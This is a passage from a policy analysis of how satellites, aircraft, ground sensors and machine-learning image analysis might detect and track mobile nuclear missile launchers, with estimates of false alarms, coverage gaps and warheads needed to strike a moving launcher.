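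In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations designed specifically to track nuclear missile launchers. He found that they would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat them. A constellation of that size no longer looks large. His cost estimate may be too high for the small satellites now on sale, but their small antennas make slow trucks harder to separate from clutter.

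### Radio interception

Radio receivers on several satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. A difference of one microsecond means the signal travelled 300 metres further to one satellite than to another, and enough of these comparisons give the transmitter's position on the ground. Interception works at night and in any weather, and covers a wide area at once. Small commercial satellites already do this to track ships and monitor the use of radio frequencies. Fetter and Sankaran expect that satellites might track mobile missile units in the same way if the units' transmissions are distinctive.

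A launcher crew can stay ready to fire without making radio transmissions, because it only needs to receive the order. In garrisons and tunnels, crews can communicate over buried cables. They are more likely to transmit after dispersing, when they report their position, ask for supplies or acknowledge an order. An intercepted signal gives the position of an antenna, which may belong to a command truck some distance from the missile, so the attacker would probably use the signal to decide where to point a camera or radar.

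### Aircraft, drones and ground sensors

Aircraft carry the same sensors much closer to the target. From 1991 the US Air Force's JSTARS, a converted airliner with a long radar under its body, imaged the ground and tracked vehicles across a theatre of war. Drones such as the Global Hawk have carried similar radars. A drone can also circle over one valley for hours and send back continuous video, which no satellite in low orbit can do.

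Aircraft have difficulty getting close enough. A country controls the airspace over its land and up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) out to sea, so in peacetime a foreign aircraft must look in from outside that airspace. At a height of 12 km it can see almost 400 km across flat country. It sees much less in mountains, because it views the ground at a shallow angle and ridges block its view. From 200 km away, a ridge 500 metres high hides about 11 km of the land behind it, ten times as much as it would hide from the radar satellite viewing Sinpo.

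American and South Korean aircraft can look into North Korea from the south and from the seas on both sides. These flights can be dangerous. In 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. Politics also affects how close to the border aircraft may fly. The two Koreas agreed in 2018 to no-fly zones along the border, which South Korea suspended in November 2023.

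India has a better view of the Pakistani garrisons near the border, in some places across flat plains. A 1991 agreement keeps each side's combat and reconnaissance aircraft 10 km from the other's airspace, but this barely reduces what a long-range radar can see. The western mountains are harder to observe. The United States has no ally bordering Pakistan from which to look in, so its aircraft would have to do so from over the Arabian Sea. American drones flew over Pakistan's tribal areas for more than a decade with the government's tacit consent, but that consent would hardly extend to a search for its nuclear weapons.

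In war the attacker can ignore the border but faces air defences. Large surveillance drones are slow and easy to shoot down until the attacker has destroyed the defender's radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Small drones are cheap enough to lose, and India and Pakistan sent many across the border in May 2025, but most have a short range and carry modest sensors. Stealthy drones might get in unnoticed, though few exist. Sending in many drones before a strike also gives the defender a reason to disperse its launchers or fire its missiles.

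Unattended ground sensors avoid some of these problems. These small devices detect the vibration, noise or magnetic field of a passing vehicle, and some have a camera. A sensor beside the only road out of a base could report a launcher's departure at any hour and in any weather. The United States dropped thousands along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But each sensor covers a few hundred metres at most, its batteries run down, and its radio transmissions may reveal it. Agents or aircraft also have to enter the country to place it. No government has said publicly whether it has such sensors near North Korean or Pakistani missile bases.

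### What the United States has in orbit

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds American spy satellites, has put hundreds of small satellites into low orbit. The NRO says they now support the tracking of moving ground targets (Machi, 2026, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). The constellation is still growing, with its third launch of the year in June, though the NRO did not disclose how many satellites were on board (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office*).

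"Support" may mean less than it seems to. In August 2025 a Space Force general said the first "actual" GMTI satellites would launch within a year, but a spokesperson corrected her the next day. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to 'enable' GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025), the satellites due in that period could help with the task but "were built primarily for other missions", and launches of dedicated ones would not begin until 2028. The general described the sensors already in orbit as optical ones and "a low-end radar capability". The NRO has several times the 35 to 88 satellites that the older studies called for, but those studies assumed large, powerful radars. Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the NRO's satellites carry radar, or how slow a truck they can detect.

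The dedicated system was still in research and development in May 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Space Force has requested $1.02 billion to buy GMTI satellites in fiscal 2027, compared with $154 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026). A further $1.06 billion would go to research on moving-target tracking, but three-quarters of that would come from a separate bill that Congress would have to pass. The Space Force has also set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. In 2025 it planned one squadron with a global role and another for the Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes Korea but not Pakistan.

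Larger sums are going to satellites that track aircraft, which are easily confused with systems for finding trucks. SpaceX's $4.16 billion contract of May 2026 is for tracking airborne targets. The 18 launches for "sensing and targeting" that the Space Force ordered in July are partly for the same purpose. They will also carry equipment for relaying data, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $1.6B to launch Space Force ‘sensing and targeting’ sats* (2026).

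Finding launchers also depends on the relays. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that a sharp, wide-area GMTI search would produce 18 gigabits per second. The relay satellites of the time would have needed between 40 minutes and three hours to transmit the data, by which time a launcher could have moved elsewhere. One of SpaceX's current communication satellites can carry 20 gigabits per second, so this bottleneck has largely gone.

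### South Korean and Indian programmes

South Korea has completed its first set of military reconnaissance satellites, known as the "425 Project". One satellite, launched in December 2023, carries optical and infrared cameras, and the other four carry imaging radar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military to Launch Fourth Reconnaissance Satellite on 22nd*. The last of the five reached orbit in November 2025 and then faced several months of testing. Together they can observe North Korea about every two hours, as Lee and Lee reported in *South launches 4th recon satellite to monitor North's military movement*, but only the four radar satellites are of much use in cloudy weather. The coverage therefore has gaps, although The Asia Business Daily's *Successful Communication Achieved One Hour After Launch* reported that South Korea could now carry out "uninterrupted surveillance" of the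 North.

To cut the interval to 30 minutes, South Korea's military plans to add 40 to 50 very small satellites and more than five larger ones by the early 2030s. A test satellite with radar was due to launch first, in the second half of 2026, according to Defense Mirror's *South Korea's Micro-Satellite System Cleared for Launch*. An official called the small satellites a vital part of "Kill Chain", the country's plan to destroy North Korean missiles before they can be fired. South Korea also has four Global Hawk drones, which can observe across the border for many hours at a time.

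India has about as many radar satellites as South Korea but a much larger country to search, so its satellites can look at each part of that country far less often. *Satellites launched so far*, the official list from India's space agency, ISRO, shows four RISAT radar satellites in operation, launched between 2019 and 2022. It also lists Cartosat-3, which carries a high-resolution camera, and EMISAT, which picks up radio and radar signals. India tried to add another RISAT in May 2025, a week after its fighting with Pakistan ended, and another Earth-observation satellite in January 2026, but lost both.

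The larger Indian programme, still mainly a plan, provides for 52 surveillance satellites, 21 from the space agency and 31 from private companies. Outlook Business' *India to Fast-Track Military Satellite Launch Under ₹26,968-Crore Mission* gave April 2026 as the date for the first and the end of 2029 for the last. The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) puts the budget at $3.2 billion, or about $60 million per satellite. An Indian official said the new satellites would add radar imaging by day and night and in all weather, but did not mention moving-target radar.

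Until those satellites are in orbit, India will depend heavily on aircraft and drones to watch Pakistan between satellite passes. It flies Israeli-made Herons, and in October 2024 it ordered 31 larger American MQ-9B drones, with deliveries due to begin around 2029. These drones can watch the border region in peacetime, but they mostly can't see the garrisons further inland unless they enter Pakistani airspace. India cannot count on help from American satellites for an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces, whereas South Korea, as an American ally, can expect such help in a war with the North.

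## What does machine analysis add to the search?

More satellites do not help an attacker if nobody has time to look at the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the American government, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its data could triple over the next five to ten years. It wants software to screen the data first and pass only the interesting parts to analysts.

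Most of this software uses machine learning, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) divides into training and inference. In training, a model adjusts its internal numbers until they capture patterns in example data, and in inference it applies those patterns to new data. For image recognition, the examples are usually pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it.

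### From images to suspects

The software starts with detection, which means finding every object in an image that might be a heavy vehicle. This removes the worst human bottleneck, because most of any satellite image contains nothing of interest. In *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), Chern, Groener and colleagues at Lockheed Martin searched satellite images of all of Pennsylvania for gas fracking wells in two hours, using a single graphics processor. Four processors did the work about four times as fast. Pennsylvania is almost exactly the size of North Korea. Smaller objects take longer because the software needs sharper images. A search for aircraft in Crimea, which is less than a quarter the size of Pennsylvania, took 12 hours.

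The system found 90% of the wells in its test images, and 84% of its detections were correct. It did equally well in North Dakota, a region it had not been trained on. Lowering the detection threshold would find more wells but also produce more false detections. Labelling took only about two minutes for each of 12,214 wells, but the team could use the coordinates of American wells that state governments publish. Anyone searching for missile launchers lacks this advantage. For Russian wells, the team found no such records and had to look for examples in Google Earth.

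Classifying each object by vehicle type is harder. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*, Pritt (2020) tested a classifier on a public collection of images with a resolution of 0.3 metres. The classifier put 73% of objects in the right class but recognised only 28% of utility trucks. It also mistook a quarter of ground graders for bulldozers or front loaders. Vision models have improved a good deal since 2020, and a launcher is larger and more distinctive than a utility truck. But the software must still distinguish launchers from other large vehicles, such as fuel tankers and heavy transporters, and it needs pictures of the enemy's own vehicles to do so.

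Analysts can avoid part of this problem by watching known sites for change. The software compares each new image with a record of how the site usually looks and flags any difference, such as an open garage or a new row of trucks. It needs no launcher pictures, only earlier images of the same place, which satellites have been gathering for years. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, regards this technology as mature in *Sensing the Threat*. The satellite company Maxar (2025) won an NGA order to count aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars automatically at many specified places at once. One person could therefore watch far more garrisons than before. But the software may flag harmless changes, such as snow or a delivery of building materials, and it can't watch a base that nobody has found.

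### Following a suspect

Once a launcher leaves its base, it may appear in a photograph, then as a dot on a moving-target radar, then in another photograph half an hour later. Tracking software has to determine which of these sightings belong to the same vehicle. It calculates how far the vehicle could have driven in the meantime and looks for a match within that area. No team of analysts could do this for thousands of vehicles at once. But errors accumulate: if the software links each sighting to the next correctly 95% of the time, a chain of ten links is entirely correct only 60% of the time. Better software can't do much when there is a long gap in coverage and several similar trucks are nearby, because no sensor collected the data needed to tell them apart.

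Software can also learn an enemy's routines from months or years of sightings. NGA hopes to use such records to anticipate missile launches. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said a model might detect, for example, a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or idle. For a missile force, the useful routines might include which roads the launchers take to exercises and which support trucks leave first.

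These are peacetime routines, though. Bracken (2020) states in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. If so, there is no record of a full dispersal, and software would have to predict one from exercises, in which crews may use only some of their hiding places.

Combining sensors can make weak evidence useful. A short radio signal from a valley and an unclear shape in a radar image of the same valley may each reveal little, but together they might justify sending a drone. Bracken, a political scientist who studies how businesses use data, expects this kind of combination to matter more than any single sensor. His list includes drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informants, and he thinks only AI could direct so many sources and extract targets from what they collect. Combining them is difficult in practice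 because the sensors view a place at different times, from different angles and with different errors in position. Maxar, now Vantor, has a new NGA contract for software that reconciles images that differ in these ways and picks out small changes, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Finally, software can direct where satellites look next. NGA describes a service that continuously offers its satellite schedulers options, based on where the satellites are, what users have asked for and what has just happened. Pierson gives the example of a container ship that an automated system kept under observation after its behaviour aroused suspicion. She also wants satellites to process images on board, so that they can send alerts before the full image reaches the ground. Scheduling depends much less on secret data than recognising launchers does, because its main inputs are orbits, weather and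 the list of suspected launchers. But the satellites will mostly observe ordinary trucks if those make up most of the list.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when it looks for something rare. As an illustration, suppose there are 10,000 heavy vehicles in a country and 50 of them are missile launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It produces

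0.95 × 50 ≈ 48 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100 false ones,

so only about a third of its alarms are right. If its false alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be only 10 false alarms, and about 83% of all alarms would be right. Improving the detection rate hardly affects this share. A detector that found all 50 launchers but still flagged 1% of the other vehicles would also be right only a third of the time.

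This still helps analysts a great deal, because they have about 150 vehicles to check instead of 10,000. But satellites may photograph the country many times a day, and each pass produces new false alarms. With 24 passes a day and five minutes for each check, the false alarms alone would take 200 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

Further looks at the same vehicles can improve the result. If the software detects a launcher with probability *p* on each look, independently of the others, the chance that it flags the launcher at least twice in three looks is

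*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This comes to 99.3% for a launcher (*p* = 0.95) and 0.03% for any other vehicle (*p* = 0.01). A second type of sensor can also help, even if it is worse than the first. The table includes a radar that confirms 90% of launchers and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles.

| Rule for an alarm | Launchers found (of 50) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
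| One look, 1% false alarm rate | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |
| One look, 0.1% false alarm rate | 47.5 | 10 | 83% |
| Flagged in both of two looks | 45.1 | 1 | 98% |
| Flagged in at least two of three looks | 49.6 | 3 | 94% |
| Flagged by the camera, then by the radar | 42.8 | 5 | 90% |
| At least two of three looks, but 50 look-alikes are flagged every time | 49.6 | 50 | 50% |

Requiring a detection in both of two looks removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more launchers. Misses are the greater problem for an attacker who wants to disarm the country. With a single look, the chance of flagging all 50 launchers is 8%. Requiring detections in at least two of three looks raises it to about 70%, if the errors are independent.

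Errors are often not independent from one photograph to the next. A fuel tanker that resembles a launcher in one photograph will probably resemble one in the next. The last row of the table assumes that half the false alarms come from such vehicles, and three looks then leave the attacker with one false alarm for every correct one. Misses are also correlated. If two launchers stay in tunnels all day, no number of photographs will reveal them, and the chance of finding all 50 is zero.

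A second sensor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Radar may distinguish a launcher from a truck of the same length and colour, but according to Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, some tanker trucks in the 1991 Gulf War looked like launchers in both infrared and radar. Human review can also fail to provide an independent check. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case built from real technologies, an analyst has three minutes to review a computer's assessment and approves it after reading only part of the evidence.

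The result also depends on where the software searches. Suppose 30 of the 100 heavy vehicles around a missile base are launchers. The original detector would correctly flag 28 or 29 of them and, on average, mistake fewer than one of the other vehicles for a launcher. Anything that narrows the search, such as an informant's report or a launcher seen leaving its garage, therefore makes the same software's alarms much more reliable.

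### The Pentagon's launcher programmes and Maven

In June 2018 Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* disclosed that the United States had several classified programmes to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers with AI. The Trump administration had asked for $83 million for one of them, more than three times its budget the previous year. One pilot project focused on North Korea, and the military was already testing an early prototype for tracking launchers. The developers searched for patterns in data that included images from foliage-penetrating radar. Budget documents showed plans to extend the work to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups. Some officials thought parts of it could be working by the early 2020s, but the results are not public.

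Much more is known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. There are now two related systems, as Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains. NGA Maven detects objects in imagery. Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence with reports from friendly units and presents them together on one screen for commanders.

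Both have reduced the labour of targeting. The American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had 2,000 people. According to Whitworth, a team of 20 using the two systems has matched or exceeded its performance. He also told Defense One that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%. Analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with help from NGA Maven, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. These figures measure speed and volume, but not the share of targets that the software missed, which an attacker planning a disarming strike most needs to know.

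The war with Iran greatly increased the use of Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a formal programme with its own place in the budget. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

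That is about 340 targets a day. An attacker with such capacity could strike all of the roughly 150 vehicles flagged in the example, if it used conventional weapons and was willing to destroy about 100 ordinary trucks. False alarms therefore protect a small arsenal less than they seem to. But the 13,000 targets were of all kinds, and the total does not show how many launchers escaped.

Some human bottlenecks remain. Pierson found that as of January 2026, before the Iran campaign, American intelligence and defence organisations still relied mainly on analysts who scanned images by hand. She blames the technology less than training, procurement rules and uncertainty about who is responsible for errors. Computing power is also short. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres.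 It has asked Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

### When the software is confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. The developers first used a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant to look for one surface-to-surface missile, then a different sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles. The software was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence rating was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

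The software's overconfidence was a bigger problem than its low accuracy. A commander with 100 alarms from this system would have expected 90 missiles and found 25. If the software had reported 25% confidence, he would have known to ask for another look. Combining sensors makes the problem worse, because a fusion program that gives more weight to high-confidence reports will tend to favor the sensor that is wrong.

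More recent systems appear to be much better. NGA says that Maven's models now meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The agency also has more varied training data, including a shared collection of 1.4 million optical and radar images from several commercial satellite companies (NGA 2025). It has planned a data-labelling contract worth more than $700 million and started a pilot scheme to accredit models for robustness. The Air Force result is therefore a poor guide to current software's accuracy on familiar targets.

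The Lockheed Martin system did well in North Dakota, but only the region was new, since the satellite and the type of target were the same as in training. In a war, the weather, the viewing angle and the crews' behaviour might all be unfamiliar at once, and some crews would be trying to deceive the software.

### Can software learn from so few launchers?

Loss and Johnson (2019) make a well-developed argument against AI-enabled disarming strikes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* Developers have plenty of pictures of commercial trucks but few of missile launchers, so a model trained for overall accuracy will tend to call everything a truck. In the example with 10,000 vehicles, software that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time and find no launchers. Developers can add synthetic pictures, such as altered copies of real ones, but Loss and Johnson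 expect the model would then flag trucks that resemble the synthetic launchers.

They also argue that a picture shows a vehicle's shape but not its function. If 60 of North Korea's 400 similar launchers were nuclear-armed, as supposed earlier, then even with software that recognised every launcher perfectly, only 15% of the launchers it found would be nuclear-armed. Loss and Johnson's last objection is that a disarming strike happens only once, so nobody can test the software beforehand under real conditions.

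Loss applied the argument to North Korea in his longer paper. Lieber and Press had calculated that radar satellites and drones could keep about 97% of the country's roads in view, and they assumed that any launcher in view would be found. Loss objected that a person or software must still recognise it. If software recognised 95% of the launchers in view, the share found would fall from 97% to 92%, and it would be lower still if some launchers were off the roads.

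A few weeks later Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that AI would not work alone. Analysts could check its alarms against other images or send a drone for a closer look. Knowledge of the enemy's doctrine and habits could narrow the search. The drones and satellites that look for nuclear forces would also collect pictures of them that developers could use to train the AI. Kallenborn accepted that AI was unlikely to threaten nuclear forces from day to day, but thought an attacker might need only one brief "window of opportunity" in which it knew where all the weapons were.

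Machine analysis can narrow the search for mobile missiles, as the missile-base example shows. Human checking corrects only some of its errors. Analysts who review the alarms can discard the false ones, but they don't see the launchers that the software failed to flag. An attacker waiting until every launcher has been found would therefore struggle to recognize that moment, because the software's output would look much the same if it had missed three.

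Loss and Johnson's argument about unbalanced data is now the weakest part of their case. Developers can make a missed launcher count for more in training than a false alarm, or lower the threshold for raising an alarm. Pritt limited the number of examples from common classes and gave each class a weight based on its size. In his work, a few dozen pictures of a similar-looking vehicle helped an excavator detector rule it out, but weren't enough for a general classifier to recognise it reliably. The detector kept mistaking ground graders for excavators, so he added ground graders as a separate class, with only 83 examples. The share of excavators it found rose from 89% to 95%, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 81% to 91%. But the general classifier, trained on the same collection, recognised only 37% of the ground graders.

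Newer vision models need fewer labelled images. Developers first train a large *foundation model* on a very broad collection of images, then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller set. Pierson reports that such models already work across different sensors and environments with less labelling, except for the fine distinctions that targeting requires, such as telling one model of Russian tank from another. Labels for these distinctions are hard to obtain and go out of date when the enemy modifies its vehicles or changes its camouflage. North Korea's new modular launchers pose this kind of problem.

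Synthetic images have also become more useful. From photographs of a military parade, an engineer can build a three-dimensional model of a launcher and produce images of it from any angle, in any light or partly covered by a net. Training on these images would help a recogniser handle the change of viewing angle that caused the Air Force's to fail. Adding realistic images of tankers and transporters should also reduce the false alarms that Loss and Johnson predicted. But the images can only show hiding methods that the engineer knows about or has thought of.

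Their objection about testing is harder to answer, although an attacker can do some testing in peacetime. North Korea often fires missiles, and each launch reveals where a launcher was at a known time. Analysts can then check whether the software had flagged the vehicle in images from the previous hours. Doing this for dozens of launches would give a measured detection rate and new images for training. That rate would probably overstate how well the software would perform in wartime, because a crew preparing a test that state media will broadcast has less reason to hide than a crew expecting an air attack.

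## Can a launcher be tracked long enough to be destroyed?

A correct alarm shows where a launcher was when the sensor detected it. The launcher may have moved by the time analysts check the alarm, commanders decide what to do and the weapon flies to the target. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the flight alone takes 20 to 40 minutes for an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. A cruise missile would need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China.

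The delay does not matter if the launcher stays where it is. Glaser and Fetter think the United States could easily destroy a launcher that stays parked for more than 30 minutes after being located. But an attacker seldom spots a launcher at the moment it stops. Suppose he needs 20 minutes from sighting to impact and is equally likely to spot the launcher at any point during its stop. His chance of hitting a launcher he has spotted is two in three if the crew stops for an hour, one in three if it stops for half an hour, and zero if it always leaves within 20 minutes.

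### How far can a launcher get?

Once the launcher drives off, an attacker without a newer sighting has to assume that it could be anywhere within reach. At speed *v*, a vehicle gets at most *vt* from its last known position in time *t*, so it must be somewhere in a circle with an area of

π(*vt*)².

At 40 km/h, a launcher can travel 13 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 km². If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers 28 km², and about 20 warheads would match the circle's area. Because round areas must overlap to leave no gaps, even the most efficient pattern needs 21% more warheads, or about 24, plus a few for the edge.

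A launcher confined to one straight road is much easier to hit. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere along 27 km of road, counting both directions. Each warhead covers up to 6 km of road, so five are enough. The table gives the number of warheads needed for other delays, rounded up and without allowing for overlap.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance at 40 km/h | Area of circle | Warheads for the circle | Warheads for one road |
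|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 2 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 13 km | 560 km² | 20 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 40 minutes | 27 km | 2,230 km² | 80 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 km² | 712 | 27 |

The area of the circle grows with the square of the delay, while the stretch of road grows only in proportion to it. If a president takes five extra minutes to decide, raising the delay from 20 minutes to 25, the circle's area grows by 56% and the stretch of road by 25%.

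These figures agree fairly well with Fetter and Sankaran's published estimates. For missiles that take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, the road column gives five to nine warheads, within their range of several to a dozen. The circle column gives 20 to 80, and they expect at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among roads or leave them. Most real road networks fall between these two cases. If the road forked 5 km away in each direction, the launcher could be anywhere on 43 km of road after 20 minutes, and the attacker would need about eight warheads.

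Glaser and Fetter estimated that destroying 25 Chinese DF-31A launchers might take as few as 25 weapons if the launchers were parked, but 100 to 300 nuclear weapons if they were moving in predictable directions along roads. They thought it unlikely that such a large vehicle could leave the road or would have a dense network of suitable roads.

The result also depends heavily on the 3 km blast radius. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of a weapon's explosive yield, so a warhead with an eighth of the yield has half the blast radius. Covering the 20-minute circle would then take 79 warheads instead of 20. With conventional warheads that destroy a launcher within 50 metres, it would take about 71,000, which is impractical. A launcher moving at 40 km/h leaves a 50-metre radius in under five seconds, so a conventional weapon must either hit it while it is parked or follow it until impact.

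If a drone overhead can keep a launcher in view and guide a missile onto it, one missile may be enough to destroy it. But once the launchers have scattered, the attacker needs a separate drone for each, and more to relieve those that run low on fuel. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article on China's nuclear forces, points out that aircraft and drones can wait over an area for a launcher to appear only if the attacker controls the air.

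### Correcting the aim in flight

The attacker could also update a missile's target position after launch. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear-armed ballistic and cruise missiles to receive such updates, because it fears that an enemy might interfere with the updates and perhaps divert a warhead.

Sending a present-day ballistic missile an update on the launcher's position during flight would not help much, because its warheads can't manoeuvre after they separate from the last powered stage, about ten minutes after launch. On a 30-minute flight, a position sent just before separation would be 20 minutes old when the warheads arrived. Covering the circle the launcher could have reached by then would take 20 warheads, compared with 45 without the update.

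A warhead that can steer as it re-enters the atmosphere would make a much greater difference. It can shift its course by hundreds of kilometres, but only in the last minute of flight. A launcher can move only 0.7 km in that time, so a single nuclear warhead would destroy it if a sensor had just reported its position. The United States fitted a steerable warhead to its Pershing II missile in the mid-1980s, but to improve accuracy, not to chase vehicles. Hypersonic gliders, which enter the atmosphere much earlier, could make larger corrections sooner. Fetter and Sankaran cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that gliders could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with steerable warheads.

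They conclude that an attacker using satellite tracking against mobile missiles needs either a large force for barrages or many new long-range missiles. The new missiles would also need a satellite or drone to see the launcher in the last few minutes of flight, because otherwise they could not receive an updated target location.

### Losing a launcher between satellite passes

A coverage gap is a period when no sensor is watching a place. Satellite operators often quote the average gap, but *A Semi-Analytical Method for Calculating Revisit Time for Satellite Constellations* (2018) explains that designers normally consider the longest gap as well. The longest gap is more useful to missile crews because they can wait for it before moving. If satellites pass at alternating intervals of 5 and 35 minutes, the average gap is 20 minutes, but a crew that waits for the 35-minute gap can drive 23 km.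 The area it could then be in is three times as large as the average gap would suggest.

Commercial satellites leave much longer gaps. A presentation at ICTP, a physics research centre in Trieste, puts the average gap in the northern hemisphere at under two hours for radar satellites and under six for optical ones. After two hours, the circle the launcher could be in would cover a sixth of North Korea.

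Crews can work out when most of these gaps will occur, because satellites follow predictable orbits. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) says that any country capable of building a long-range missile could track satellites that carry interceptors and find the gaps in their coverage. The same should be true of surveillance satellites, but a radar satellite can point its beam in different directions, so a crew may know when a satellite could detect it but not whether the beam was pointed its way. A careful crew would stay hidden through every pass that could detect it, which would leave less time to move.

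An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) explains why even short gaps in surveillance are so damaging to the attacker. It describes the attacker's knowledge as a probability distribution over each launcher's possible locations. A sighting narrows the distribution, and so does an image of an empty road, because it rules out some routes the launcher could have taken. Each gap widens the distribution again. A sensible crew therefore moves only during the gaps and hides the rest of the time, and the attacker gradually loses track of the launcher without ever seeing it move.

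The effect adds up across gaps, even when they are hours apart and satellites watch the roads in between. After three 20-minute gaps, a launcher at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 40 km of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 km². Covering that area would take nearly 180 warheads.

This argument holds only if launchers can reach hiding places in time. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can't reach a tunnel 20 km away in 20 minutes, so a satellite may detect it in the open. The attacker may also know where the tunnels are. If only 12 are within reach, the attacker can strike 12 entrances instead of 5,000 km², perhaps with conventional weapons. The number of hiding places, and how many of them the attacker doesn't know about, can therefore matter more than the area of the circle.

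Waiting until all the launchers are visible at once would not work either. If each of 20 launchers were in the open half the time, independently of the others, all 20 would be visible together about once in a million looks. The proposal concludes that an attacker would have to track the whole force day and night, in all weather, for days or even weeks before a strike, and remember where each launcher had gone into hiding.

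Radio interception can fill some gaps, although it may give only a rough position. Green and Long argue that a rough position could be enough, since an attacker can barrage the area around it. If interception placed a parked launcher within 5 km, six warheads with a lethal radius of 3 km would cover that circle, allowing for overlap between their lethal areas. If the launcher then drove for 20 minutes, the circle's radius would grow to 18 km and the attacker would need about 38 warheads, even ignoring overlap. A rough position therefore helps mainly against a crew that has stopped for a long time or transmits often.

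### Two models of radar tracking

Lieber and Press's 2017 model, in which 97% of North Korean roads are in view, is the best-known case for the attacker. Loss's objection was about recognising the launchers, but time is also a problem. A launcher on a visible road may have been on a hidden one a few minutes earlier, and may be back in a tunnel before a weapon arrives.

Even at a single moment, having 97% of the roads in view may not be enough for a disarming strike. If 20 launchers were spread at random over the roads, the chance that all of them were in view would be 54%. For 60 launchers, it would be 16%.

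The Stanton Foundation proposal says that Lieber and Press play down regular gaps in coverage of tens of minutes, and so suggest, probably wrongly, that a fairly small number of satellites could track mobile missiles. The criticism is convincing for satellites alone, but Lieber and Press also included drones, which can stay over one area. If drones kept almost every road in view continuously, the crews would have few gaps to use, and a launcher that entered a tunnel could not leave without the attacker seeing it. The 97% coverage would then be much more useful to the attacker than the same coverage from satellites that come and go.

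Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation in East Asia, asked in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) whether the United States could combine all the tracking data very reliably and get it to the right people in time to act. Machine analysis has since made much of this faster, but deciding to start a nuclear war would probably still take longer than the analysis.

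In his MIT thesis, MacDonald modelled the process from satellite detection of launchers to an attack on them. He designed several constellations of radar satellites and simulated their passes many times with random variations to estimate how often they would detect launchers. A second model calculated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew. A third covered the resulting areas with warheads to test whether an attack was feasible. He applied the models to an opponent with nuclear forces comparable to the attacker's and to one with weaker forces.

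His estimate of a few hundred billion dollars for 50 or more satellites depends heavily on the price of large radars. Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that small commercial satellites could cover the same area as 50 of his for $25–50 billion, if his are similar to those in the Congressional Budget Office's study. A rich country could afford that, but the small satellites have small antennas, so the saving is more certain for taking radar images of parked vehicles than for tracking slow-moving ones.

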